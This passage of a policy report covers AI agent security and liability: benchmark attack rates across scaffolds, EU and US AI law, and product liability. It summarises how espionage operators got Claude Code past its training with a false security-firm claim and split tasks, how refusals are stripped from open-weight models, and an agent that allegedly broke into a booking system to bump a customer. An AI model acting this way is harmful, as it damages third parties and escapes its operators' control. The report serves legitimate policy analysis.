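| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. In one case it released secret credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the scaffolds differ in how they present the source of a message and who authorised it, though they don't claim to have proved this.

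The model still matters a great deal. Averaged over the three scaffolds, attack success ranges from 24 percent for MiniMax M3 to 67 percent for Kimi K2.6, a spread of 43 points. Averaged over the four models, it ranges from 33 percent for Nanobot to 55 percent for OpenClaw, a spread of 22 points. Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack success rate in every scaffold. A model's safety record is therefore useful to a buyer, but a buyer who relied on it alone could have been badly wrong about GLM-5.2.

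Noticing an attack often didn't prevent it. MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw identified a risk in 97.9 percent of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2 percent. Attacks on the scaffold's own settings worked best in all three scaffolds. An agent that is setting up a connection has a legitimate reason to change security settings, so a harmful change looks like part of the task.

Another AI model, GPT-5.4, graded the runs. It agreed with automatic checks on whether an attack had succeeded in 89.7 percent of a sample. That level of disagreement is too small to explain a fourfold gap, but it could easily reverse the order of two models a few points apart.

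By contrast, a 2026 study by Gringras, cited by Starace, found that the scaffold made little difference to safety scores once the questions had the same format. The study covered 62,808 test runs on six leading models. The two findings may be compatible, because the HarnessRisk attacks come through files, settings and extensions that the scaffold handles.

OpenAI has evidence that both the model and the scaffold affect whether an agent stays within its authorised target. It built new tests of this after its agents broke into outside systems during security tests in July 2026. Gertler and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack other systems could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used its production scaffold and instructions instead of its research setup. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its target 48 percent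 of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Both results come from OpenAI and apply only to those tests.

### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

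Almost every part was generic. The group relied mainly on free programs that security professionals use to test networks, and connected them to the model through MCP. The group's own work was mostly the software that divided up the tasks and passed results from one stage to the next. To get past the model's training, the operators told it they worked for a legitimate security firm, and they split the campaign into small tasks that each looked routine.

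The model added speed and scale. A skilled team could have used the same programs without it, but would have needed many more people to work on so many targets at once. The model's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. It could do so because every request passed through its servers, where staff could connect tasks that seemed harmless on their own. Several outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for anyone to verify its claims. The attribution and the 80 to 90 percent figure are therefore supported mostly by Anthropic's own statements.

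### Five places for a safeguard

The attackers got past the model's training before the provider detected the campaign, and some of the targets' defences also failed. Whether a safeguard works depends heavily on whether the person using the agent is the victim or the attacker. In the delivery-address example, the manager is honest and the danger comes from a hostile email, but in the espionage case the users were hostile and also controlled the scaffold.

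| Place | Information available there | Honest user, hostile email or extension | Hostile user | Hostile user with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training | The text of the current task | Helps, but unreliably | Helps until the user disguises the task | The user can train it away |
| Provider's filter | All requests to that provider | Can block known attacks | Can find patterns and close accounts | Absent if the user runs the model |
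| Scaffold's permissions | The exact action and the user's settings | Can block the action or ask first | Little help if the user controls the scaffold | Little help |
| Registry | An extension's code and publisher | Can remove bad extensions | Little help, since the user can write tools | Little help |
| Service acted upon | The credential and the request | Can limit and undo damage | Works as ordinary security | Works in the same way |

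A model keeps its training in every scaffold that uses it, so the training protects users of all of them. But the model cannot independently check a claim such as "I work for a security firm". Users can also remove the training from an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the weights. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

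A provider's filter can draw on many conversations at once, which is how Anthropic connected the espionage tasks. But it can also block authorised security work, as Fable 5's filters can. Some people use open-weight models through hosting companies. Those companies could filter requests too, but a hostile user can switch to another host or run the model privately.

The scaffold's permissions are the best protection for an honest user, because they apply just before an action happens. They also work with open-weight models. HarnessRisk attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, succeeded 65.4 percent of the time in Hermes and 37.3 percent in Nanobot. But users can switch permissions off, and people who face constant approval boxes tend to click through them. Shi and DiFranzo recommend asking before actions that are consequential, hard to reverse, or affect someone other than the user,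 and note that an approval box shown after a payment is too late.

A registry can stop a bad extension from reaching thousands of people without its operator needing access to their conversations. The postmark-mcp case shows that the operator has to check every update as well as the first version. If the registry keeps track of who has installed an extension, it can also warn them, though a scaffold would have to act on the warning to disable the extension. Someone who installs a tool from a private website gets none of this protection.

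The service being acted on is the only one of the five that doesn't depend on how the request was made. The database company can limit how many records an account changes in an hour, keep the old address, and write to Ms Okafor before sending a parcel to the new address. These measures work against a careless manager, a thief with a stolen password and an agent running any model. But the service usually lacks context, so a valid request to change one address looks the same whether the manager wanted it or a hostile email prompted it.

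Several safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model ignores 80 percent of malicious instructions and an approval step stops 80 percent of the rest, so 4 percent get through (0.2 × 0.2). If the approval step is a second copy of the same model, the wording that misled the first copy may also mislead the second, and close to 20 percent could get through. Persuasive wording doesn't affect a fixed rule such as "never export the whole customer list", but the rule also blocks a manager's rare legitimate export.

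No single organisation controls all five places. Reid and colleagues find that an organisation can govern its own agents by itself, but becomes less able to do so as those agents interact with other companies' systems and the open internet. The sales manager's employer can tighten the scaffold's permissions today, but it can't retrain the model, inspect the provider's traffic or add an undo function to another organisation's database.

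## Which AI laws cover the model and which cover the system built on it

One company may train a model, another may write the scaffold, and a third may run the database that the agent changes, so an AI law has to specify which duties each company has. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one set of rules for models and another for the systems built on them. American state laws on advanced AI apply almost entirely to the companies that train the largest models.

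### The two tiers of the AI Act

The model tier covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if its training used ten times as much computing.

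Under the Act, a model's *provider* is the company that puts it on the European market under its own name. A provider must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt from the documentation duties.

That exemption doesn't apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this class. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but the Commission won't accept good safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the class. A filter like Fable 5's could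 help a provider meet these duties but wouldn't exempt it from them.

A model becomes an AI *system* when somebody adds parts to it. According to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the added part can be as simple as a user interface, so a chat window is enough, and a scaffold with an email tool certainly is. A company that puts its own model into its own product has the duties for models and the duties for systems.

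Under the EU AI Act, the duties on a system depend mostly on its purpose. The heaviest apply to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is systems for uses listed in Annex III under eight headings, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document it, allow for human oversight, and carry out a *conformity assessment* before selling it.

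The model tier thus resembles the missile regime's payload test, which measures what an aircraft can do, and the system tier resembles the ban on flying an armed drone. The model tier can cover a powerful model before anyone knows what it will be used for, while the system tier can cover a weak model that sorts job applications.

### When a downstream company takes over the provider's duties

Article 25 covers what happens when somebody other than the original provider changes a system or its use. A distributor, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

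- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

A company can change an AI system's purpose without any technical work on the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool with it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and the system returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

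Schnurr's paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from clear and narrow duties. But the difficult cases it raises are real. Suppose the company licenses the chat system as an assistant for all its staff, and someone in the personnel department uses it to compare job candidates. Nobody has built a recruiting tool, yet the assistant may influence who gets the job. If such use were enough to trigger Article 25, many ordinary employers would become providers.

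The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider tells customers in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to stop providers from using vague product descriptions to avoid the high-risk rules. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. A line in the terms of service excluding such a use isn't enough if the advertising shows people using the product to screen applicants. The Commission issued the draft for consultation in May 2026. It isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

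A change to a system that is already high-risk is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. Schnurr describes a retailer that bought a system for ranking outside applicants, then used it to judge employees for promotion and added analysis of video recordings. That is probably a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether it would be one if the retailer only lowered the score needed to reach the shortlist, using a setting the vendor supplied. A vendor that writes a broad initial assessment leaves its customers more room to make changes.

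Systems can also interact badly without anyone modifying them much. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery, and two other vendors' systems use the scores to advise on anaesthetic and watch for complications. The first vendor recalibrates its system, which makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what they mean. The other two systems may then give worse advice, although nobody has changed them. The update may not be a substantial modification of any single system. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission would treat several systems that feed into one another's decisions as a single system for classification. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that this extends to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.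 But classifying the combination as high-risk doesn't determine which vendor must check it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, specifies what the original provider must give a company that takes over its duties: technical documents, descriptions of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Suppliers of models, tools and other components must also sign a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system about the help it needs. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine. People who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model.

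One large exception is that a provider owes the new provider no help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This seems fair to a small company that never wanted its product used in hospitals, but it also gives every provider a reason to add such a sentence. A customer that then makes the change anyway has the full duties of a provider but no right to the information it needs to carry them out. The documentation duty in the model tier still applies to a company that supplies a bare model through a programming interface, whatever its terms say about high-risk use.

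### One third of the original training compute

Article 25 concerns systems, and the Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

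Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and a second company then trains it further on medical records, using 5 × 10^24 operations.

modification ÷ original training = (5 × 10^24) ÷ (6 × 10^25) ≈ 8 percent

The company used far less than a third of the original model's training compute, so it isn't the provider of a new model. If the developer hadn't disclosed that compute and the company couldn't work it out, the limit would instead be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, because the model is in the systemic-risk class. The same training would exceed that limit, so the company would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission.

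The Commission chose a proportion instead of a fixed amount because a fixed limit would treat equal changes differently. Training a large model on a given quantity of new data takes more computing than training a small one. The Commission also reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk from such a large modification, which implies that the provider can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

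Yet some small modifications greatly affect a model's safety. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training. In this example, that would be under 6 × 10^23 operations, well below either limit. Williams and colleagues cite one study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's own interface so that it acted on harmful instructions, and another in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened models' safety training. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

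The threshold also leaves it unclear who has modified a model that never leaves its developer's servers. The Commission suggests in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. If so, a customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface might not count as the modifier, and the developer would remain responsible.

### A company that adds tools and a scaffold without training

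A software company might rent access to a powerful model, write a scaffold, connect it to email, a web browser and a code runner, and sell the result as an office agent. Because the company does no training, its modification uses no training compute and falls below the one-third threshold. The company therefore isn't the provider of a model, however much its scaffold improves the model's performance.

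If the original developer has clearly excluded the European market, a company that builds the model into a system and sells it there counts as the model's provider. Otherwise the company is only the system's provider, and its duties depend on what the agent is for. The dates below reflect the amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026.

| Applies from | Rule | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
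| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to support staff training in AI, which the 2026 law made looser | Applies |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of model providers | Fall on the model's developer |
| August 2, 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and to mark synthetic content | Applies, though systems already on sale had until December 2, 2026 to add the marking |
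| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented | Applies if the agent can make images, video or similar material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | Apply if the agent's purpose is on the list |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products | Apply if the agent is, for example, a safety component of a medical device |

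Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay also covers Article 25's rules on taking over a provider's duties, because they are in the same part of the Act. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the delay doesn't affect the duties of model providers.

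If the company sells its agent for screening job applicants, it will have the full set of high-risk duties from December 2027. If it sells the agent for general office work and consistently excludes the Act's listed high-risk uses, it has few duties under the AI Act beyond telling people they are dealing with an AI system and marking the text it generates. The Act doesn't require the company to limit the agent's credentials, make the agent ask before taking irreversible actions, or test whether a hostile email can take control of it. Other laws, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products, may cover part of this.

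The Act relies largely on the model's developer to foresee such products. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, commits signatories to testing a model with scaffolds and tools like those they expect people to use, and to trying as hard as a capable misuser would to draw out its abilities. They also agree to consider how much the model's access to tools, its autonomy and the ease of removing its safeguards add to the danger, and to keep monitoring the model after release.

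This is a sensible way to handle combinations that nobody has built yet, but how well it works depends on the scaffold used in the test, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. The developer also can't test every tool that other companies will add later.

Four gaps remain:

- **Smaller models.** A model trained with less than 10^25 operations usually escapes the safety duties, even if a good scaffold and tools make it as useful to an attacker as a larger one.
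- **Unlisted dangers.** The high-risk list mostly covers decisions about people's jobs, schooling, benefits and liberty. An agent that specialises in breaking into computer networks doesn't seem to fit any of the eight headings, though using it without permission would be a crime.
- **Information.** The Act mostly moves information downstream, from the model's developer to the companies that build on it. A scaffold company has no general duty to tell the developer what it has built or how it has gone wrong.
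- **Purposes that nobody chose.** Schnurr points out that an agent connected to a company's systems might do something on the high-risk list by itself. Article 25 assumes that a person or company decided to change the purpose.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, under the 2026 amendments, most systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the model's developer. If OpenAI sold the office agent, the AI Office would examine both the model and the scaffold, but if the software company sells it, a national authority examines the agent and the AI Office examines the model. The national authority can see the agent's permissions but little of the model, where many of the agent's failures may begin.

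### SB 1047 and copies combined with other software

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have handled the office agent very differently. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as derivatives of those models, including copies combined with other software.

The developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The original developer would therefore have been partly responsible for scaffolding that others added. Responsibility would have passed to a downstream company only if it fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so.

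That fixed amount is close to a third of the bill's threshold for covered models, so the two legislatures' advisers arrived at similar numbers. But they reasoned differently about smaller changes. Under SB 1047, the developer kept a legal duty of care for these changes, and the state's attorney general could sue. Under the AI Act, the developer has to assess foreseeable risks, while the company making the change has duties of its own if its system is high-risk.

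SB 1047 also required developers to be able to fully shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled. The duty of care was not limited to those copies, so a developer that published its weights could have owed a duty for copies it could no longer find or switch off. It could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, but few people could say in advance what counted as reasonable care in publishing weights.

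Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to the AI Act's model tier, although the Act has a separate tier for risky settings.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal draft

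A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the duty of care with disclosure requirements. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and all developers of covered models must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which the model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

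SB 53 doesn't mention derivatives, but it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". SB 1047 contained a similar exclusion. Applying the exclusion means judging how much danger the model added. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the free hacking programs would have worked without Claude, but Claude did most of the labour, so its contribution looks material. If a thief used a model only to write a cover letter for a malicious attachment, the model's contribution probably wouldn't be material.

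The law gives little help with cases in between, because it doesn't specify what to compare the model with. A separate exclusion is more precise. It applies only if the information is publicly accessible from a source other than another foundation model. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that weaker models could find the same software flaws. That is a good argument about how much danger one model adds, but it wouldn't satisfy this exclusion. The legislature may have wanted to stop every developer from excusing itself by pointing to other developers' models.

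California's SB 53 doesn't apply to a company that only writes a scaffold, because the company hasn't trained a covered model. The same is true of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Under the version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025, harm caused by someone further down the chain would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm. These conditions are stricter than material contribution. A developer could contribute a good deal to a harm and still not be held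 responsible if no practical safeguard would have stopped it.

A federal draft from June 2026 separates the development of AI from its use. Training a model is clearly development, and a bank's use of a finished chatbot is clearly use. The office-agent company falls in between because it develops a product using somebody else's model. Williams and colleagues would call it a developer, but under the Commission's one-third test it has no duties in the model tier. Lawmakers who separate development from use have to decide how to classify thousands of such companies, and the classification matters more as scaffolds do more of the work.

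### Whether to regulate models or applications

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, criticised SB 1047 in a 2024 essay for policymakers. He distinguished releasing a model, meaning publishing its weights, from deploying a system that people use. He argued that weights do nothing until someone builds them into a system, and that a developer can't guarantee what every later builder will do. A duty to guarantee safety at release would therefore stop people, including the researchers and small companies who gain most from powerful models, from publishing them. Howard would put the duties on deployment, where somebody has chosen a purpose.

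Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion. They argue that "AI safety is not a model property" and would put most defences against misuse outside the model, in places such as email filters. The HarnessRisk results partly support this view, though the choice of model mattered even more than the choice of scaffold.

But a rule on applications works only if regulators can identify the application. The office agent has no particular purpose, and a hostile user who builds a private scaffold will not register it. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign from its own servers. Howard's argument is therefore much stronger for published weights, which others can run without the provider seeing how they are used, than for hosted models.

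Williams and colleagues first recommend that any regulation of the companies that train models should require them to limit the risks from later modifications, for example by adding safeguards or restricting what customers may change. These companies have the resources to do it. They also recommend that governments publish voluntary guidance for both these companies and the developers who modify their models, monitor the downstream market, and be ready to impose narrow duties on modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Such duties might include testing a modified model for dangerous new abilities or reporting incidents. Williams and colleagues admit that verified cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm are surprisingly scarce, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause.

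The main drawback of this approach is that a developer who is punished for downstream harm, but not for blocking useful products, will block too much. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and Fable 5's wider filter shows how it can happen. Upstream duties also let a handful of companies decide what everyone else may build, including products that compete with their own. These duties do little once a model's weights are public, because users can cheaply remove its refusals.

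A third possibility is to give each company duties over what it controls and can reasonably foresee. The EU's ban on AI-made sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, in force since December 2, 2026, works this way. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make such images. A provider also breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make the images.

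The amending law's explanatory text also ties what is expected of providers to their control over the system. Providers who still run the system, for instance through a website, could be expected to follow up reports of misuse. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider distributed the system, so a developer that published its weights wouldn't have to make corrections it can't make. The ban doesn't cover developing a model with the underlying technical ability.

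Under this approach, the software company would be responsible for the office agent's permissions and approval steps, because it writes them. The developer would be responsible for the model's training and for filtering the requests it can see. Neither could use the other's contribution as an excuse. This seems better than either alternative for hosted agents, and it would close much of the gap that the AI Act leaves for companies that don't train models.

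The strongest case against a foreseeability standard is that "reasonable" and "foreseeable" are hard to apply before something goes wrong. A small company can check whether it has used a third of the original training compute, but it can't easily predict whether a court will decide it should have foreseen a new kind of attack. The ban on sexual images avoids much of this difficulty because the output to prevent is clear. A hacking tool's output can serve an attacker or a defender, and the model's developer and the company building on it may disagree about which of them could have foreseen the harm. The standard can also discourage testing, since a company that looks for dangerous combinations will find it harder to claim it couldn't have foreseen them. The law would probably also need a few fixed duties, such as keeping logs and testing the agent against hostile emails, so that companies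 don't benefit from not looking for risks.

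## Liability when a model, a scaffold and a tool cause harm together

Regulators can give each company in an AI supply chain its own duties in advance, but when an agent does damage anyway, a court may have to decide which company pays. This question has become more pressing in the United States because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

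But an AI agent often has several creators. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who owes damages when an agent goes wrong, partly because both a model's developer and its user shape its behaviour. Courts have much more experience with ordinary products that one company assembles from other companies' parts.

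### The component-parts doctrine

The *component-parts doctrine* is the US rule that the maker of a sound generic part is usually not liable for the product someone else builds with it. The best-known version is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. The Restatement isn't binding, but state courts often follow it.

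Under section 5, a company that sells a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The company substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. A manufacturing error or inadequate warnings can also make a part defective. Suppose a firm sells brake cables to a car maker. If a cable snaps under a normal load, the firm is liable. If the car maker runs a good cable too close to the exhaust and the heat melts it, the cable firm isn't liable unless it played a substantial part in deciding where to put the cable.

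Giving ordinary technical advice about a part or making it to the buyer's specification doesn't count as substantial participation. Designing a part specially to work in the buyer's product can count, as can helping to choose which part the product needs.

The doctrine protected the chemical company DuPont after a small Texas firm, Vitek, used its Teflon in jaw implants that broke down in patients' bodies. Vitek went bankrupt and the patients sued DuPont. Federal appeals courts ruled for DuPont because Teflon was a sound material with many uses and DuPont hadn't designed the implants. Had they ruled otherwise, every supplier of a general-purpose material would have to study each product its customers make, including products in fields it knows nothing about. But the rulings left many patients with nobody to collect damages from.

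Winning was expensive for DuPont too, and some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. In 1998 Congress passed a law that gave suppliers of implant materials a quicker way to get such suits dismissed. The doctrine is still much weaker than the immunity Congress gave gun makers, since it never protects a defective part.

### Warning about someone else's part

In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a maker whose product was safe until someone added a dangerous part. Two Navy veterans who had developed cancer, and their wives, sued companies that made pumps, turbines and other equipment for warships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work as intended, but the makers often delivered it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. The veterans couldn't recover damages from the Navy, which was immune, or from the asbestos makers,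 which were mostly bankrupt.

The companies argued that they had no duty to warn about a part they hadn't supplied. The appeals court had gone nearly to the other extreme and allowed claims if the makers could have foreseen the use of asbestos with their equipment. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, chose a rule between the two. A maker has a duty to warn if:

1. its product requires the incorporation of a part
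2. it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses
3. it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger

A product "requires" a part if the maker directs buyers to add it, if the maker originally fits a similar part that it knows will need replacing, or if the product is useless without it. Justice Kavanaugh rejected a duty based on foreseeability alone because people can foreseeably combine most products with many others. Makers would have to warn about all of those combinations, and users would have trouble picking out the warnings that mattered. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought the company that makes the dangerous part should be the one to warn about it.

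The decision binds courts only in maritime cases, but its test is useful for AI because it depends on whether one part needs the other. A scaffold is useless without a model, so a scaffold maker that knows the combination is dangerous would have a duty to warn. A model can answer questions without a scaffold, so its maker would often have no such duty, unless it sells the model for use in agents and tells customers to connect it to tools.

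### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that the new directive will make it easier for people to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

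The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. An AI company can therefore be a *manufacturer*. Free and open-source software is outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for any defect the software causes.

Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts consider any ability the product has to learn after release and how other products that people can be expected to use with it might affect it.

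The directive contains four rules that matter for combined products:

- **Components.** A component can be physical or digital, and it can be connected to a product as well as built into it. Its maker is liable if the component is defective, makes the whole product defective, and was added within the control of the product's manufacturer. The component maker escapes liability if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions.
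- **Control.** A manufacturer controls an addition that it makes, authorises or consents to. Making it technically possible for users to add something doesn't amount to consent.
- **Substantial modification.** A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. If no safety law defines a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must also create a hazard, change one or raise the risk.
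- **Joint liability.** If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. The companies then settle their shares among themselves under national law.

Manufacturers can't use a contract to escape their liability to an injured person. They also remain fully liable when someone else's conduct contributed to the damage, but courts can reduce an award if the injured person was at fault.

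### An agent books a full fitness class

According to Axios, a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer to make room. Axios doesn't name the companies, so the roles here are assumptions. Suppose one company trained the model and rents out access to it, a second sells the scaffold as a personal assistant, and a third supplies the assistant's web browser. The user typed only, "Get me into tomorrow's class, even though it's full."

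If this had happened in an American state that follows the Restatement, the first obstacle to a product liability claim would be the type of loss. The bumped customer lost a class, and the booking company lost whatever it spent investigating and fixing its system. Product liability law covers injury and damage to other property but usually leaves purely financial losses to contract law, and neither victim had a contract with the model maker or the scaffold maker. Both would probably have to rely on other kinds of claim.

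Suppose the break-in also deleted a member's health notes from the booking system. Her instructor therefore saw no warning about her heart condition and gave her a strenuous workout, and she collapsed. Because she was physically injured, she can at least start a product liability case, if the court treats the software as a product.

American courts are only beginning to decide who is liable when AI systems cause harm. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that the biggest AI companies take advantage of the uncertainty.

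The model maker would argue that its model is a sound general-purpose component. The ability to find a flaw in a booking system probably isn't a defect by itself, because people who repair such systems need it. But the user only asked for a place in a class, and a model that tends to respond to such requests by breaking into computers looks defective in almost any product.

The injured member would also need to show a reasonable alternative design. Her lawyers might point to test results like OpenAI's, in which GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, often didn't. But federal evidence rules don't let a plaintiff prove a defect by citing an improvement the defendant made after the injury. She could cite it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denied that.

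The company's lawyers could run the same model in other scaffolds. If the model broke into systems only in this scaffold, they would blame the integration. The HarnessRisk tests suggest that such differences between scaffolds can be large. The model maker would then be liable only if it had substantially participated in the integration, for instance by training a version of the model for this assistant. Publishing general instructions for developers would not be enough.

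The scaffold maker sells the finished product, so it is liable for a defect in the assistant even if the defect comes from the model. A plaintiff could also challenge the scaffold's own design, since the company could have limited the assistant to the booking site's ordinary forms or made it ask the user before trying anything else. Both are plausible alternative designs that an expert witness could probably demonstrate quickly.

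Under the *DeVries* test, the company might also have had a duty to warn users that the assistant could break into other people's systems, if it had reason to know this. But the injured member never used the assistant, so a warning would have helped her only if it had changed what the user did.

**The tool maker.** A web browser that loads the pages it is instructed to load is a very generic component, so its maker is probably not liable under either part of section 5. The result would be different if the maker had advertised the tool as a way to get into full classes.

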